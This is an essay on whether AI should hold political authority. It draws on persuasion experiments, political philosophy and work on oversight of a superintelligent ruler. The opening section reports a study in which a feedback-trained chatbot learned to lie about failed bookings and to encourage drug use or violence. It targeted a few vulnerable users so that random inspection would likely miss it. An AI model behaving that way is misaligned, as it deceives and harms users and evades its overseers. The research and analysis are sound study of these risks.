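An AI may never learn to exploit a rule that rewards influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether one would by training a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The chatbot had already had safety training, and at first it almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it was telling users that a failed booking had succeeded and encouraging some of them in drug use or violence. When only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, it learned to recognise them and treated nearly everyone else properly. An inspector who read 20 of its conversations at random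 would have about a two-thirds chance of seeing none with those users.

Williams and colleagues also tried mixing in more safety training and having another AI filter out bad conversations. Both helped somewhat, but filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that an AI can learn to manipulate people without anyone asking it to. It doesn't show how often today's systems do this, because the users were simulated and the model is now old.

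### What persuasion experiments have measured

Experiments show that AI can change people's political opinions, at least for a while. In the largest set, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the AI's side on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at first. About 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

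Opinions about candidates moved less in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had an AI argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans took part, and support for the AI's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. The share who said they would vote for Harris was about 3 percentage points higher after a chat with the pro-Harris AI than after one with the pro-Trump AI. In Canada and Poland, the same kind of gap was about 6 to 10 points. Participants said how they would vote if the election were that day, but Lin and colleagues didn't observe how they actually voted.

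AI is now also better than skilled people at changing opinions, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, four of them world champions, even though the debaters chose the issues and could earn bonuses. The advantage seems to come from the number of claims AI makes. When limited to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. People were also very bad at noticing its false claims. If an AI persuaded a country to accept a pension age of 67, later public approval of that age might therefore show only how well the AI argues.

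Much of the effect fades, as these follow-ups show:

| Follow-up | Topic | Share of the first effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | Social media (Velez and colleagues, discussed below) | 60% |
| One month | US presidential candidates (Lin and colleagues) | About a third |
| One month | British political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 36% to 42% |
| Five to ten months | British political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 14% |

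In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval: 0.4 to 3.3), while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A shift of 1.9 points from one conversation could still matter in a close election.

All these participants had agreed to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. That group's views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single open argument at the end moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as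 much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the effects were roughly 1 and 21 percentage points.

One reason for the small effect is that 40% of the first group never heard the argument. But even people who heard it more often didn't change their views more, perhaps because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained case. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A warning may protect people further. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found in two studies, with 1,992 and 1,216 Americans, that a short warning cut the effect of a persuasive chatbot by nearly half.

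CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described campaigns in the American elections of autumn 2026 trying out AI texting to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported that some voters were asking chatbots whom to vote for. Such requests were still rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September asked for a voting recommendation.

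Experiments have firmly established that AI can shift people's opinions in the short term, and that a small part of the shift remains after several months. Nobody has shown that AI causes lasting changes in values, such as how much a person cares about equality or about old people. The experiments also provide little evidence about an AI with power over a country, which could influence people outside of chats by deciding what schools teach and which services people grow up with.

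### Wants that shrink to fit

People also adjust what they want to what they can get, without anyone arguing them into it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person forms it by unconsciously playing down whatever is out of reach. The title comes from the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. An adaptive preference differs from a deliberate decision to want less, such as a monk's vow of poverty. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses once the option becomes available.

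The economist Amartya Sen used such cases to argue against judging a society by how satisfied people say they are. In one example, researchers surveyed people near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, and 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, so they were very unlikely to have been that much healthier. Sen thought it better to look at what people are actually able to do and be, such as staying healthy or moving about freely.

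Martha Nussbaum took this further in *Women and Human Development* (2000), which describes malnourished women in a desert region of southern India. They had no reliable clean water and apparently didn't think anything was wrong until a government programme encouraged them to expect more. A system scored on satisfaction would have counted that programme as a failure, since it made people discontented before it brought them any water. In response, Nussbaum proposed a list of ten capabilities that every government should secure for its citizens, including bodily health and control over one's environment.

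People can misuse this approach to dismiss what others say. Many disabled people report that their lives go well, and the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected to dismissing such reports as mere adaptation. A person who has learned to enjoy a different life may be right that it is going well. An outsider therefore needs evidence beyond disagreement before calling a preference adaptive. The widows' case is persuasive because a doctor can check for illness.

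Adaptive preferences are a reason not to judge everything by residents' present standard when comparing AI with ministers, even though that was the easiest solution to the bus problem. That standard may be low because past governments were bad. A good government would sometimes have to raise it, and would look worse as a result.

### Human governments shape wants too

A supporter of AI rule can reply that all this is equally true of human rulers, and there is good evidence that it is. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017) studied a politics curriculum that Chinese provinces introduced at different times. Among nearly 2,000 students at Peking University, those who had studied under it trusted officials more and free markets less, as the government had intended. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that after reunification, East Germans still wanted the state to do more than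 West Germans did, and estimated that the gap would take one to two generations to close. Media companies can also influence political choices. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) estimated that the arrival of Fox News raised the Republican vote share in towns by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points.

Ministers can also change the standard they are judged by, so their approval ratings aren't reliable evidence either. But if both ministers and the AI can do this, neither's ratings can show that the AI governs better.

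It also matters whether anyone can argue back. Where parties, newspapers and schools promote different views, a government that lowers expectations gives its opponents a reason to raise them again. The Chinese curriculum shows that human rulers can remove much of this competition, and an AI government might choose to protect it. But an AI with the final say would be well placed to weaken it, particularly if citizens already relied on a few similar models for advice and so made fewer independent judgements. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind persuasive AI could decide which positions it argues for.

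AI could also influence opinion about AI. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI systems may help form the public preferences that are supposed to guide their regulation. This is already a practical matter, since six of the twelve topics in Hewitt and colleagues' chatbot experiment were about how chatbots and people should deal with each other. If citizens' approval is what justifies an AI's rule, the AI shouldn't be the main source of that approval.

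### Values drift anyway

Bentham's Bulldog argues that values will drift whoever is in charge, which also suggests that change under AI rule is no greater loss than change under human rule. The premise is plainly true. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists cultural drift, generational change and sudden changes in circumstances among the causes, and criticises AI developers for treating values as fixed. Few people today would want a government bound to the values of 1800.

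But not every cause of a change in values is acceptable. A juror may change their mind several times during a trial, but it would still be wrong for the defendant to change it with a bribe. The objection is to a ruler who gains from a particular change and can bring it about. This objection applies to Policy B, but not when residents expect less of their buses because they have all bought bicycles.

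*Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers a way to permit some influence and forbid the rest. It would compare how a person's preferences develop under an AI with how they would have developed under some baseline, then cap both the total difference and how fast it grows. If expectations of the buses would have fallen by 2 points anyway, only the other 6 would count against the cap. A city could estimate the baseline for a few years by keeping some randomly chosen districts under the old arrangements. After thirty years of national AI rule, no such districts would be left. Someone would also have to set the cap, and a tight one would have stopped the programme that taught Nussbaum's villagers to expect clean water.

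### Who certifies what people would want on reflection

The most ambitious reply, which returns to ideal reflection, is that the AI could follow the wants people would have if they knew more and thought better. Policy B presumably couldn't change those wants. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something like this in 2004 under the name "coherent extrapolated volition". Bentham's Bulldog adds that if you know a wiser version of you would want something, you already have a reason to bring it about.

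This is convincing in simple cases. The philosopher Peter Railton imagined Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make things worse. If he knew this, he would want to drink clear fluids, and a friend would help him more by bringing water than by bringing milk. A doctor can confirm the dehydration without asking what Lonnie wants, and Lonnie will soon feel better if he drinks the water.

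We have nothing so definite to establish what a roofer would conclude, after ideal reflection, about how much younger workers owe older ones. The answer may depend on the order of the roofer's experiences. A roofer who first spends a month with 25-year-olds struggling to pay rent might reach a different conclusion from one who first spends a month with retired roofers in pain. Both would have learned the same facts by the end, and it isn't obvious that either would have reflected badly. An AI that chose the order could then influence the conclusion without lying.

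As with the moral parliament, the AI would have to forecast the outcome of such reflection, and someone other than the AI or its developer should certify the forecast. The roofer seems the fairest person to ask, but if the AI has guided their reflection, their agreement at the end is weak evidence that the forecast was right. The forecast might have helped bring about its own result, as the stable bus model's prediction of 75% did. Carroll and colleagues accordingly count extrapolated volition among the rules that give priority to one version of a person, and point out that choosing the version takes a moral judgement.

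A country could still run a limited test of such forecasts. The AI would file sealed predictions of what citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, would conclude about pensions. The assemblies would then deliberate with human advisers who disagreed with one another, and without access to the AI or its predictions. If the predictions matched the assemblies' conclusions, that would be decent evidence that the AI understands people's considered views, and a good reason to consult it between assemblies.

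However, the organisers would choose the advisers and the briefing papers, and a few weekends of discussion fall well short of ideal reflection. For the test to stay useful, the assemblies would have to keep meeting without AI, and their members would have to come from a public whose views the AI hadn't already formed. If an assembly's conclusion is what shows that the AI was right, it would be odd to follow the AI when the two disagree.

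## Test the step from better judgement to authority

Suppose an AI judges better than ministers and voters, even about how to weigh a roofer's lost year of retirement against a younger worker's payroll tax. It correctly recommends a pension age of 67. Nobody yet has a duty to obey the AI, because a correct recommendation isn't a law. A supporter of AI rule still has to explain how better judgement gives the AI authority.

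### Being right and being in charge

Estlund calls skipping that explanation the expert/boss fallacy. In a 2006 debate with Caplan on the website Cato Unbound, he considered the idea that economists should get more votes because they know best. He compared it to reasoning, "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule."

The argument from better judgement to authority is missing a principle that connects knowledge with power. The obvious one, that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws, is implausible. Under it, Estlund says, people could settle whether Catholics have a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholics are correct. If Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide. The principle is no more plausible for economists or an AI.

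Under Estlund's qualified acceptability requirement, nobody has authority over others without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. A qualified view may be mistaken, as long as it isn't crazy or vicious. Estlund suspects that no claim to be the political expert could pass this test. Educated voters, for example, might share a hidden bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good. For Estlund, their claim fails if a reasonable person could worry about such a bias, even if it doesn't exist.

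After an AI has built a long record of accurate forecasts, hardly any qualified person could deny that it predicts the pension fund's balance well. But many could doubt its judgement about what younger workers owe roofers, for instance because they suspect that its developer's values influenced that judgement. Under the requirement, a government could therefore rely on the AI's forecasts but could not give it the final say about ends, even if its judgement about ends was excellent.

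Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, reports that critics of the requirement doubt whether anyone can draw a principled line between qualified and unqualified views. The line would matter a great deal here because a supporter of AI rule might say that people who distrust a thoroughly tested AI are like people who deny that vaccines work, so their objections shouldn't count.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that the requirement doesn't block every argument for rule by experts, and that Estlund overlooks some plausible kinds. But he also thinks greater expertise doesn't always justify greater authority, because the available options may depend on who is choosing. Suppose people comply more willingly with a pension reform they helped make, so the best reform an elected government can achieve is worth 90 points. Under AI rule, strikes and tax evasion limit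 the best reform to 70. Voters who choose their second-best option, worth 75, still do better than an AI that chooses perfectly.

Lippert-Rasmussen's argument could also favour AI, because an AI that people trusted more than their politicians might have better options to choose from. So the argument shows only that skill at choosing isn't enough to settle who should choose.

### A right to competent government

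In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan tries to avoid the expert/boss fallacy by arguing only that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses, not that experts should be. Under his competence principle, it is unjust to use force to take away people's lives, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly, on the basis of an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. A jury that convicts a defendant for being Muslim violates this principle, and so does a majority that rejects a candidate for being black.

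The principle is about how people decide, not whether they happen to be right. Brennan imagines a doctor who asks a witchdoctor which drug to prescribe, and the witchdoctor reads the answer in alphabet soup. Even if the soup spells out the right drug, the doctor has exposed the patient to a serious risk. The principle also applies to each decision separately. If a jury convicts someone carelessly, the jurors' good decisions in other cases don't help that defendant.

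The principle that citizens have a right to competent decisions may be the most promising way to connect skill with the right to rule, because it lets citizens demand good judgement. If voters set the pension age out of ignorance or spite, they wrong the roofer, and an AI that decided carefully would not. But the principle sets only a minimum standard, just as a patient has a right to a competent surgeon but not to the best one in the country. Ministers who study the forecasts and listen to roofers could be competent even if an AI would choose better.

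A supporter can reply that the minimum rises as better methods appear. A surgeon who ignored an available scan today would be incompetent, although surgeons before scanners existed were not. Ministers who ignored a proven AI might one day be incompetent in the same way. That seems right, but ministers could meet the new standard by consulting the AI. The principle would count against human rule only if people still decided incompetently with the AI's advice.

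Even then, disqualifying the voters wouldn't give the AI a right to govern. Brennan says his principle leaves open whether there should be bosses at all. He also accepts the qualified acceptability requirement, and concludes that democracy with universal suffrage and rule by the competent are both unjust, though rule by the competent is less unjust. A supporter of AI rule could use the same reasoning to defend it as the lesser injustice, but would have to show that it is less unjust than an elected government that consults AI.

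### A satnav, a doctor and a government

The philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception of authority connects skill to duty more directly. Roughly, he argued that you should accept someone's authority if you would act on the reasons you already have better by obeying them than by deciding for yourself. Their order then replaces your own judgement on that point, since you would lose much of the benefit if you reopened the question every time. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly, as it often is in love.

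A satnav offers a simple version of this service. A driver wants to catch a flight, and the satnav has live traffic data the driver lacks. If overruling it on a hunch usually makes the driver late, the driver has good reason to follow it without rethinking each turn. But that reason depends on the driver's aim, so someone who would rather see the coast does nothing wrong by ignoring the satnav.

A doctor can give orders that people have a duty to follow. In Viehoff's example, someone has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation but can tell another passenger how to do it. The passenger already has a duty to help save a life, and following the doctor is the best way to do that, so the passenger should do what the doctor says because the doctor says it. A machine can have this kind of authority too. Public defibrillators analyse a patient's heart rhythm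 and give bystanders spoken instructions, and a bystander who ignored those instructions because of a hunch would act wrongly.

The doctor's authority is still conditional. If there were no good reason to resuscitate the patient, the doctor's order wouldn't create one. Governments claim more authority. Viehoff points out that they order parents to send their children to school whether or not the parents want them to have a decent life, and they enforce the order. To justify such an order, a government has to weigh all the competing reasons, including moral ones.

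| | Satnav | Doctor on a plane | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the aim comes from | The driver | The passenger's existing duty to help | Partly the government itself |
| Who should follow the instructions | A driver who wants to get there quickly | The passenger who is helping | Everyone in the territory, according to the government |
| How people can tell whether the guidance is good | Journey times | Medical training and patients' recovery | Results for facts and means, but moral judgement for ends |

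Raz thought that governments often have less authority than they claim. On his view, a government might have authority over most people on drug safety, but not over an expert pharmacologist who knows more than its officials. This limit could help the case for AI rule. If an AI judged drugs better than every pharmacologist, none would be exempt because of their expertise, and the AI could have wider authority than any human government has had.

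This is the best argument for moving from better judgement to a duty to obey. A supporter only has to claim that people would do what they ought to do more often if they obeyed the AI, not that the AI deserves power. Raz's exception still leaves room for disagreement, because it may be more important for a country's people to make some choices themselves than to get them right.

### Why people may not have a duty to obey the same expert

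Viehoff builds on Raz's idea but thinks it fails for political rule. He grants that some people judge political questions better than others, and that obeying an expert can sometimes be a duty. But if obedience is supposed to make up for your own poor judgement, you need to be able to tell whom to obey.

Suppose you are right 70% of the time, a real expert is right 90% of the time, and an impostor is right only 20% of the time. If you pick the real expert with probability q, obeying your pick makes you right with probability

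0.9q + 0.2(1 − q)

This is more than 70% only if q is above about 71%. Viehoff says that people usually have to be quite a bit better at identifying the expert than at judging the question itself. That is too strong as a general rule, because the threshold depends on how often the impostor is right. If the impostor is right half the time, you benefit from obeying your pick as long as you identify the expert more often than you would by choosing at random.

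Political authority also requires most people to have a duty to obey the same expert, and Viehoff thinks this is unlikely when people disagree about ends. Moral judgements can't be checked independently, so people have to assess a moral adviser by their own moral views. A roofer and a 25-year-old who still disagree about pensions after careful thought will probably find different advisers more reliable. Each might then have reason to obey some expert, but no expert would have authority over both. People can agree more easily on general qualities such as a lack of bias, but many candidates may have those.

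AI could make agreement easier, since there are only a few leading models and everyone might recognise the same one as the best forecaster. But developers can give models different values, and roofers and younger workers might trust different models about what is fair. Viehoff allows one way to recognise a better moral judge. If you often disagree with someone at first but agree once you have had time to think, you have some evidence that they judge better than you do under time pressure. A country could look for this pattern in its disagreements with an AI, as long as the AI hadn't persuaded people to change their minds.

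People could also settle on one ruler for reasons unrelated to skill, as young children obey their parents. If citizens obeyed an AI because it was popular, they would benefit as long as the popular AI also had good judgement. Viehoff expects such links to weaken, because power attracts people who acquire the popular trait without the skill. Citizens who don't know why obeying is good for them would have trouble noticing the change. A developer might, for example, replace a trusted model but keep its name.

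Viehoff's argument allows for expert authority over narrower questions. If citizens have voted for a duty to limit the spread of a disease, he says, the government's chief scientist may have authority over how they carry out that duty. An AI could have similar authority over where to put a flood wall once a council has decided to build one.

Viehoff's argument also allows voters to choose an official for their skill. If people have a duty to obey a president because of the office, they have that duty whether or not the president is an expert. A Forethought interview with Bentham's Bulldog discusses electing AI representatives, including a "President Claude". Its authority would come from the election, and its skill would be a good reason to vote for it. But Viehoff thinks voters must weigh skill against other things, such as the value of making decisions as equals, so being the most skilled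 candidate doesn't give anyone a right to the job.

### Whether government is a service

Alexander's comparison of robot legislators with robot refuse collectors suggests that most of this debate is unnecessary, since people don't ask what gives refuse collectors the authority to empty bins.

But a city that hires a refuse company decides how often it should come, inspects the work and can give the next contract to someone else. A legislature that writes pension law decides who pays as well as what people get, and it can also change the standards by which people judge its work. A legislature of robots with the final say would set the terms of its own work, judge its own performance and decide what everyone pays.

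It is also unclear who the customer would be. Nearly everyone in a street wants the bins emptied and can agree about whether it happened. But a pension law may take money from a 25-year-old so that a roofer can retire earlier. If one is satisfied and the other is not, neither can claim to be the customer whose view counts.

Customers can also usually go elsewhere, whereas a citizen faced with a bad government decision "cannot walk away", as Brennan puts it. Some people can emigrate, but they may lose their job, home and friends, and another country has to let them in. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) points out that online platforms give their users a contract but no membership or representation. Users who also couldn't leave would have even less protection.

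In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) suggests measuring power by how strongly it affects people, how much of their lives it covers, and how many people one agent holds it over. A refuse company has little power by the first two measures, while an AI with the final say over a country's laws would have a great deal by all three. Lazar adds that if another person or company effectively controls an AI, they hold the power. People would therefore need to know whether they were accepting the AI's rule or its developer's.

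Alexander can reply that people accept many services they can't easily leave. A household usually has only one water supplier, for example, and few people want to elect its engineers. This is fair, but a regulator or council normally sets the supplier's standards and can limit its prices. The comparison therefore supports letting robots draft laws to a brief that voters or their representatives have set, but not letting the robots write the brief.

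### What people would lose if an AI decided well

Some philosophers think people would lose something valuable under AI rule even if every decision were good. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) begins with a proposal by the philosopher Alexander Guerrero to replace elected legislatures with groups of about 300 people chosen by lot. Each group would cover one subject, such as farming or tax. Members would serve for three years, with a third replaced every year. Guerrero argues that such groups would be harder for rich interests to influence, reflect public opinion better and make better laws.

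Slater extends this reasoning to an imaginary AI called Landru, which uses surveys and social media to learn what people want and writes excellent policies. Politicians increasingly copy its proposals, until a referendum puts Landru in charge. If following public opinion and governing well were all that mattered, and Landru did both better than a legislature chosen by lot, people ought to use Landru.

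Slater rejects that conclusion because the public also has to authorise important decisions. An assistant who orders new office furniture without asking has wronged the employer, even if the employer would have ordered the same furniture. According to Slater, people are autonomous only if they are responsible for the shape their lives take, and something similar is true of a society. The public needs a regular say, so voting once to obey Landru isn't enough. It also needs enough information to understand what it is approving, though not every voter has to follow the AI's reasoning, since some can explain it to others. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, also hold that people must authorise the power algorithms have over them.

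A society can be autonomous while its individual members have very little autonomy, which is a difficulty for Slater. If a roofer votes for a retirement age of 65 and the country chooses 68, the roofer hasn't obviously shaped their own retirement. Many voters also know little about the laws their representatives pass, so strictly requiring informed approval would rule out much of democracy today. A weaker requirement is more plausible. It would allow an AI to draft a pension law if voters or their representatives could understand the reasons for it and reject it.

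Donahue, who has a different objection, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by AI. This is clear for the objection that epistocracy insults less educated citizens by ranking them below their neighbours, since an AI government could treat all citizens as equally unqualified. It is less clear for Estlund's worry about hidden bias, because an AI can have hidden biases too.

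Donahue nevertheless thinks every kind of epistocracy is flawed, because it gives a people too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement together. When a country votes to abolish slavery after decades of argument, its people have achieved something. If an AI had abolished it for them, the law would be just as good, but the achievement would not be theirs. A supporter could reply that creating a good AI and handing it power would itself be a great achievement, but it would be a single one, and later generations would have little chance to add to it.

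The slavery example also shows the weakness of this objection. If the AI would have ended slavery thirty years sooner, an enslaved person could hardly accept thirty more years of slavery for the sake of other people's moral record. Donahue's point is more persuasive when waiting harms nobody as badly, as in a debate over dividing public money between parks and museums.

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that handing high-stakes decisions to AI, including those made by judges, doctors and citizens, risks degrading human dignity even if the AI always agrees with human experts. A defendant may reasonably want a judge to face them and take responsibility for the sentence. It is less obvious that a roofer has the same interest in who calculates their pension, especially if the alternative is an official they never meet.

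Bentham's Bulldog thinks such losses are far too small to outweigh the possible benefits. He cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, and argues that AI rule could be expected to benefit billions of beings for every person who lost a say. If that were true, it would be hard to insist on everyone's right to vote. But the argument depends on the benefits being that large and on AIs being more likely than humans to look after digital minds. It could justify overriding people's claim to a share in ruling to prevent a catastrophe, but it would give little support to letting an AI set the pension age because its choice was slightly better.

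### A ruler far more capable than the people it rules

The gap between ministers and voters is small compared with the gap that supporters of AI rule expect between superintelligent AI and people. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost sets out six conditions for giving an artificial agent a governing role:

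- Legitimacy: there is a defensible case for its authority.
- Accountability: it must explain its actions and face consequences for doing badly.
- Correction: people can correct it or shut it down.
- Non-domination: people can effectively contest its power.
- Limited scope: it handles only what lower levels of government can't.
- Resilience: it copes with stress without sudden collapse.

Rost applies these conditions to a superintelligence with a limited governing role and finds structural failures in four of the six. Better institutions might fix the problems with scope and resilience. The other two problems need new theory, because citizens may be unable to follow the AI's reasons, and a permanent gap in ability may leave them unable to contest its power. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls people dominated if someone could interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does.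 On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, and so are the subjects of a kind AI they can't control.

Central banks show why the size of the gap in ability matters. Most voters couldn't set interest rates, but a legislature can ask other economists whether the bank is doing well, and can change its mandate. With a superintelligence, people might have no independent experts able to check its decisions. Rost points out that several safeguards could then fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the AI.

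Rost's test is demanding, since a proposal must meet all six conditions to pass, and Rost admits that existing institutions don't meet them all perfectly. A very capable AI might also explain its decisions better than ministers do, and people can often follow an explanation they could never have worked out themselves. But they would still need some way to tell whether the reasons the AI gave were its real ones or only persuasive ones.

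Good explanations could also affect whether people accept a decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that even correct decisions look arbitrary when a system can't give reasons that people understand. But people can accept a ruler who has no right to rule, so acceptance alone wouldn't give an AI authority. A good character wouldn't give it authority either. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, argues that a model's personality, however good, is no substitute for the democratic process. The post credits America's success to checks and balances, not to presidents who were saints or geniuses.

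### Treating AI's judgement as one reason among others

Even without the authority to govern, an AI might be so much more reliable than people that they should believe whatever it concludes. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines this view, which it calls "AI preemptionism". On this view, when an AI is a recognised authority on a subject, its answer should replace your own reasons rather than add to them, much as Raz thought an authority's orders should.

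The main argument for this view is that mixing your own judgement with a better one makes you less accurate. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and a minister 70% of the time about which of two plans will cost less, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 32% of cases, and the AI is right in about 89% of those. A minister who always follows the AI is right 95% of the time. One who overrules it in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, is right 82.5% of the time.

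Lange prefers a total-evidence account, on which the AI's answer is one reason to weigh with the others. Lange worries that people will assume a successful AI has considered everything, will find its mistakes hard to notice, and will give up their own reasons without getting understandable ones in return. They should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations, and otherwise defer:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
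- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

In practice this is close to preemptionism with exceptions for strong new evidence. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, so the odds are 19 to 1 that it has picked the right plan. The roofers' union then gives the minister injury records that the AI hasn't seen, and such records are 30 times as likely to exist if the plan is wrong as if it is right. Since 30 is greater than 19, the records should change the minister's mind. Weighing evidence by its strength avoids the losses from overruling the AI at random. It also gives ministers a reason to keep up their own expertise, since they have to recognise when an exception applies.

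A very large gap in reliability makes the exceptions rarer. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, the odds that it is right are 999 to 1, and the same injury records are no longer enough to justify disagreeing with it. The minister should still show them to the AI, but if it has taken them into account and hasn't changed its answer, the minister has little reason to disagree. Other people would rarely be reliable enough to count as a conflicting authority, and other AIs might share the same errors. On questions where the AI has been thoroughly tested, Lange's account would then lead to almost the same behaviour as preemptionism.

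But the 99.9% applies only to questions like those in the test. Suppose the AI earned that record on forecasts, and the minister thinks there is a 10% chance that it doesn't carry over to the new question, in which case the AI is no better than a coin toss. The chance that it is right is then

0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.949

The odds fall from 999 to 1 to about 19 to 1, and the union's records are again strong enough to change the minister's mind. Lange's account therefore holds despite a very large gap in reliability when people have real doubts about whether the gap extends to the question at hand. They have much more reason to doubt this for what younger workers owe roofers than for next year's pension bill. A minister who believed the AI completely on both questions could still think that parliament should set the pension age.

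## Ask what changes when many handovers add up

Supporters of AI rule can also argue only for handing over individual tasks. A council might let AI forecast floods, then schedule buses, then plan road repairs, each time after a fair test. Ministries might do the same with tax audits and drug approvals. Raz's account of obedience seems to allow this, since on his view someone can have authority over one subject but not another. If officials have a duty to hand over each task that AI does better, AI could end up making nearly every decision without anyone having proposed that it should govern.

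### Whether a duty in every part makes a duty for the whole

This version assumes that if officials ought to hand over each task, they ought to hand over all of them. But a company may be able to let any one of its engineers take August off and not all of them at once, because each absence is harmless only while the others are at work. Similarly, the evidence for handing over a task usually comes from a trial in which people kept doing everything else, so it supports handing over that task only while the rest of government stays as it was.

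Suppose a hospital's AI calculates that sending older patients home earlier would save €2 million a year. The council's AI calculates that refusing more requests for care-home places would save €1 million. Each estimate is correct as long as the other service doesn't change. If both go ahead, frail patients go home early with nobody to look after them, and many return to hospital, costing €5 million.

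| Yearly saving | Council funds care places as before | Council refuses more places |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital keeps patients as long as before | €0 | €1 million |
| Hospital sends patients home earlier | €2 million | −€2 million |

Together, the two savings lead to a loss of €2 million, although neither system made a mistake in its own task. Charging one service for the readmissions would prevent the loss, but neither AI's task includes deciding which service to charge. If the council pays, it keeps funding care places and the public saves €2 million. If the hospital pays, it stops sending patients home early, but the council still refuses places and the public saves only €1 million.

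A supporter could reply that one AI should run both services, which would solve the money problem. Human departments also push costs onto each other this way, so the example is no reason to leave everything to people. But the combined job is less bounded than either part, because it includes deciding how much an old person's wish for a care place should count against a shorter wait for a hospital bed. Testing also gets harder as systems multiply. Twenty systems form 190 pairs and can be switched on and off in more than a million combinations.

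Errors add up too. If an AI makes 20 independent decisions, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. People who are right 90% of the time would get all 20 right only about 12% of the time. The AI does better, but a good score on each task still guarantees little about the whole. For a 95% chance of getting all 20 right, it would need to be right about 99.7% of the time on each.

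How much this matters depends on how the decisions are connected. One mistake in 20 decisions about unrelated potholes does little harm, but one mistake in 20 steps of building a flood barrier may let the river in. If copies of one model make all 20 decisions, the errors probably won't be independent. In the extreme case, all 20 are right 95% of the time and all 20 are wrong the other 5%, and 20 mistakes at once are much harder to recover from than one at a time.

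### What no bounded task contains

Even if every trial went well and no two systems interfered with each other, a government would still have work that isn't part of any bounded task.

Someone has to set the agenda. In the pension example, majority preferences run in a circle, so each of the three remedies loses to one of the others. Suppose parliament votes on two of them and then puts the winner against the third. If everyone votes sincerely, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever arranges the votes can choose the result without voting. Whoever sets the agenda can also leave questions off it. If parliament asks an AI for the best pension age, the AI may answer perfectly without anyone having considered whether roofers should be able to retire earlier than lawyers.

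Someone also has to weigh one field against another. One AI may correctly forecast that €10 million would give patients a total of 200 more years of life, and another that the same sum would help 8,000 children read better. Even if both AIs have perfect records, we can't tell from those records where the money should go.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a bounded task. Officials who treat finding welfare fraud as a bounded detection problem have already decided, perhaps without noticing, how many false accusations they will accept for each cheat they catch. Suppose 1% of 100,000 families cheat, and a system catches 90% of the cheats while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It will flag 900 cheats and 4,950 innocent families. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, Sorota describes automated welfare checks in the Netherlands that led to false fraud accusations against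 more than 20,000 families and helped bring down the government in 2021.

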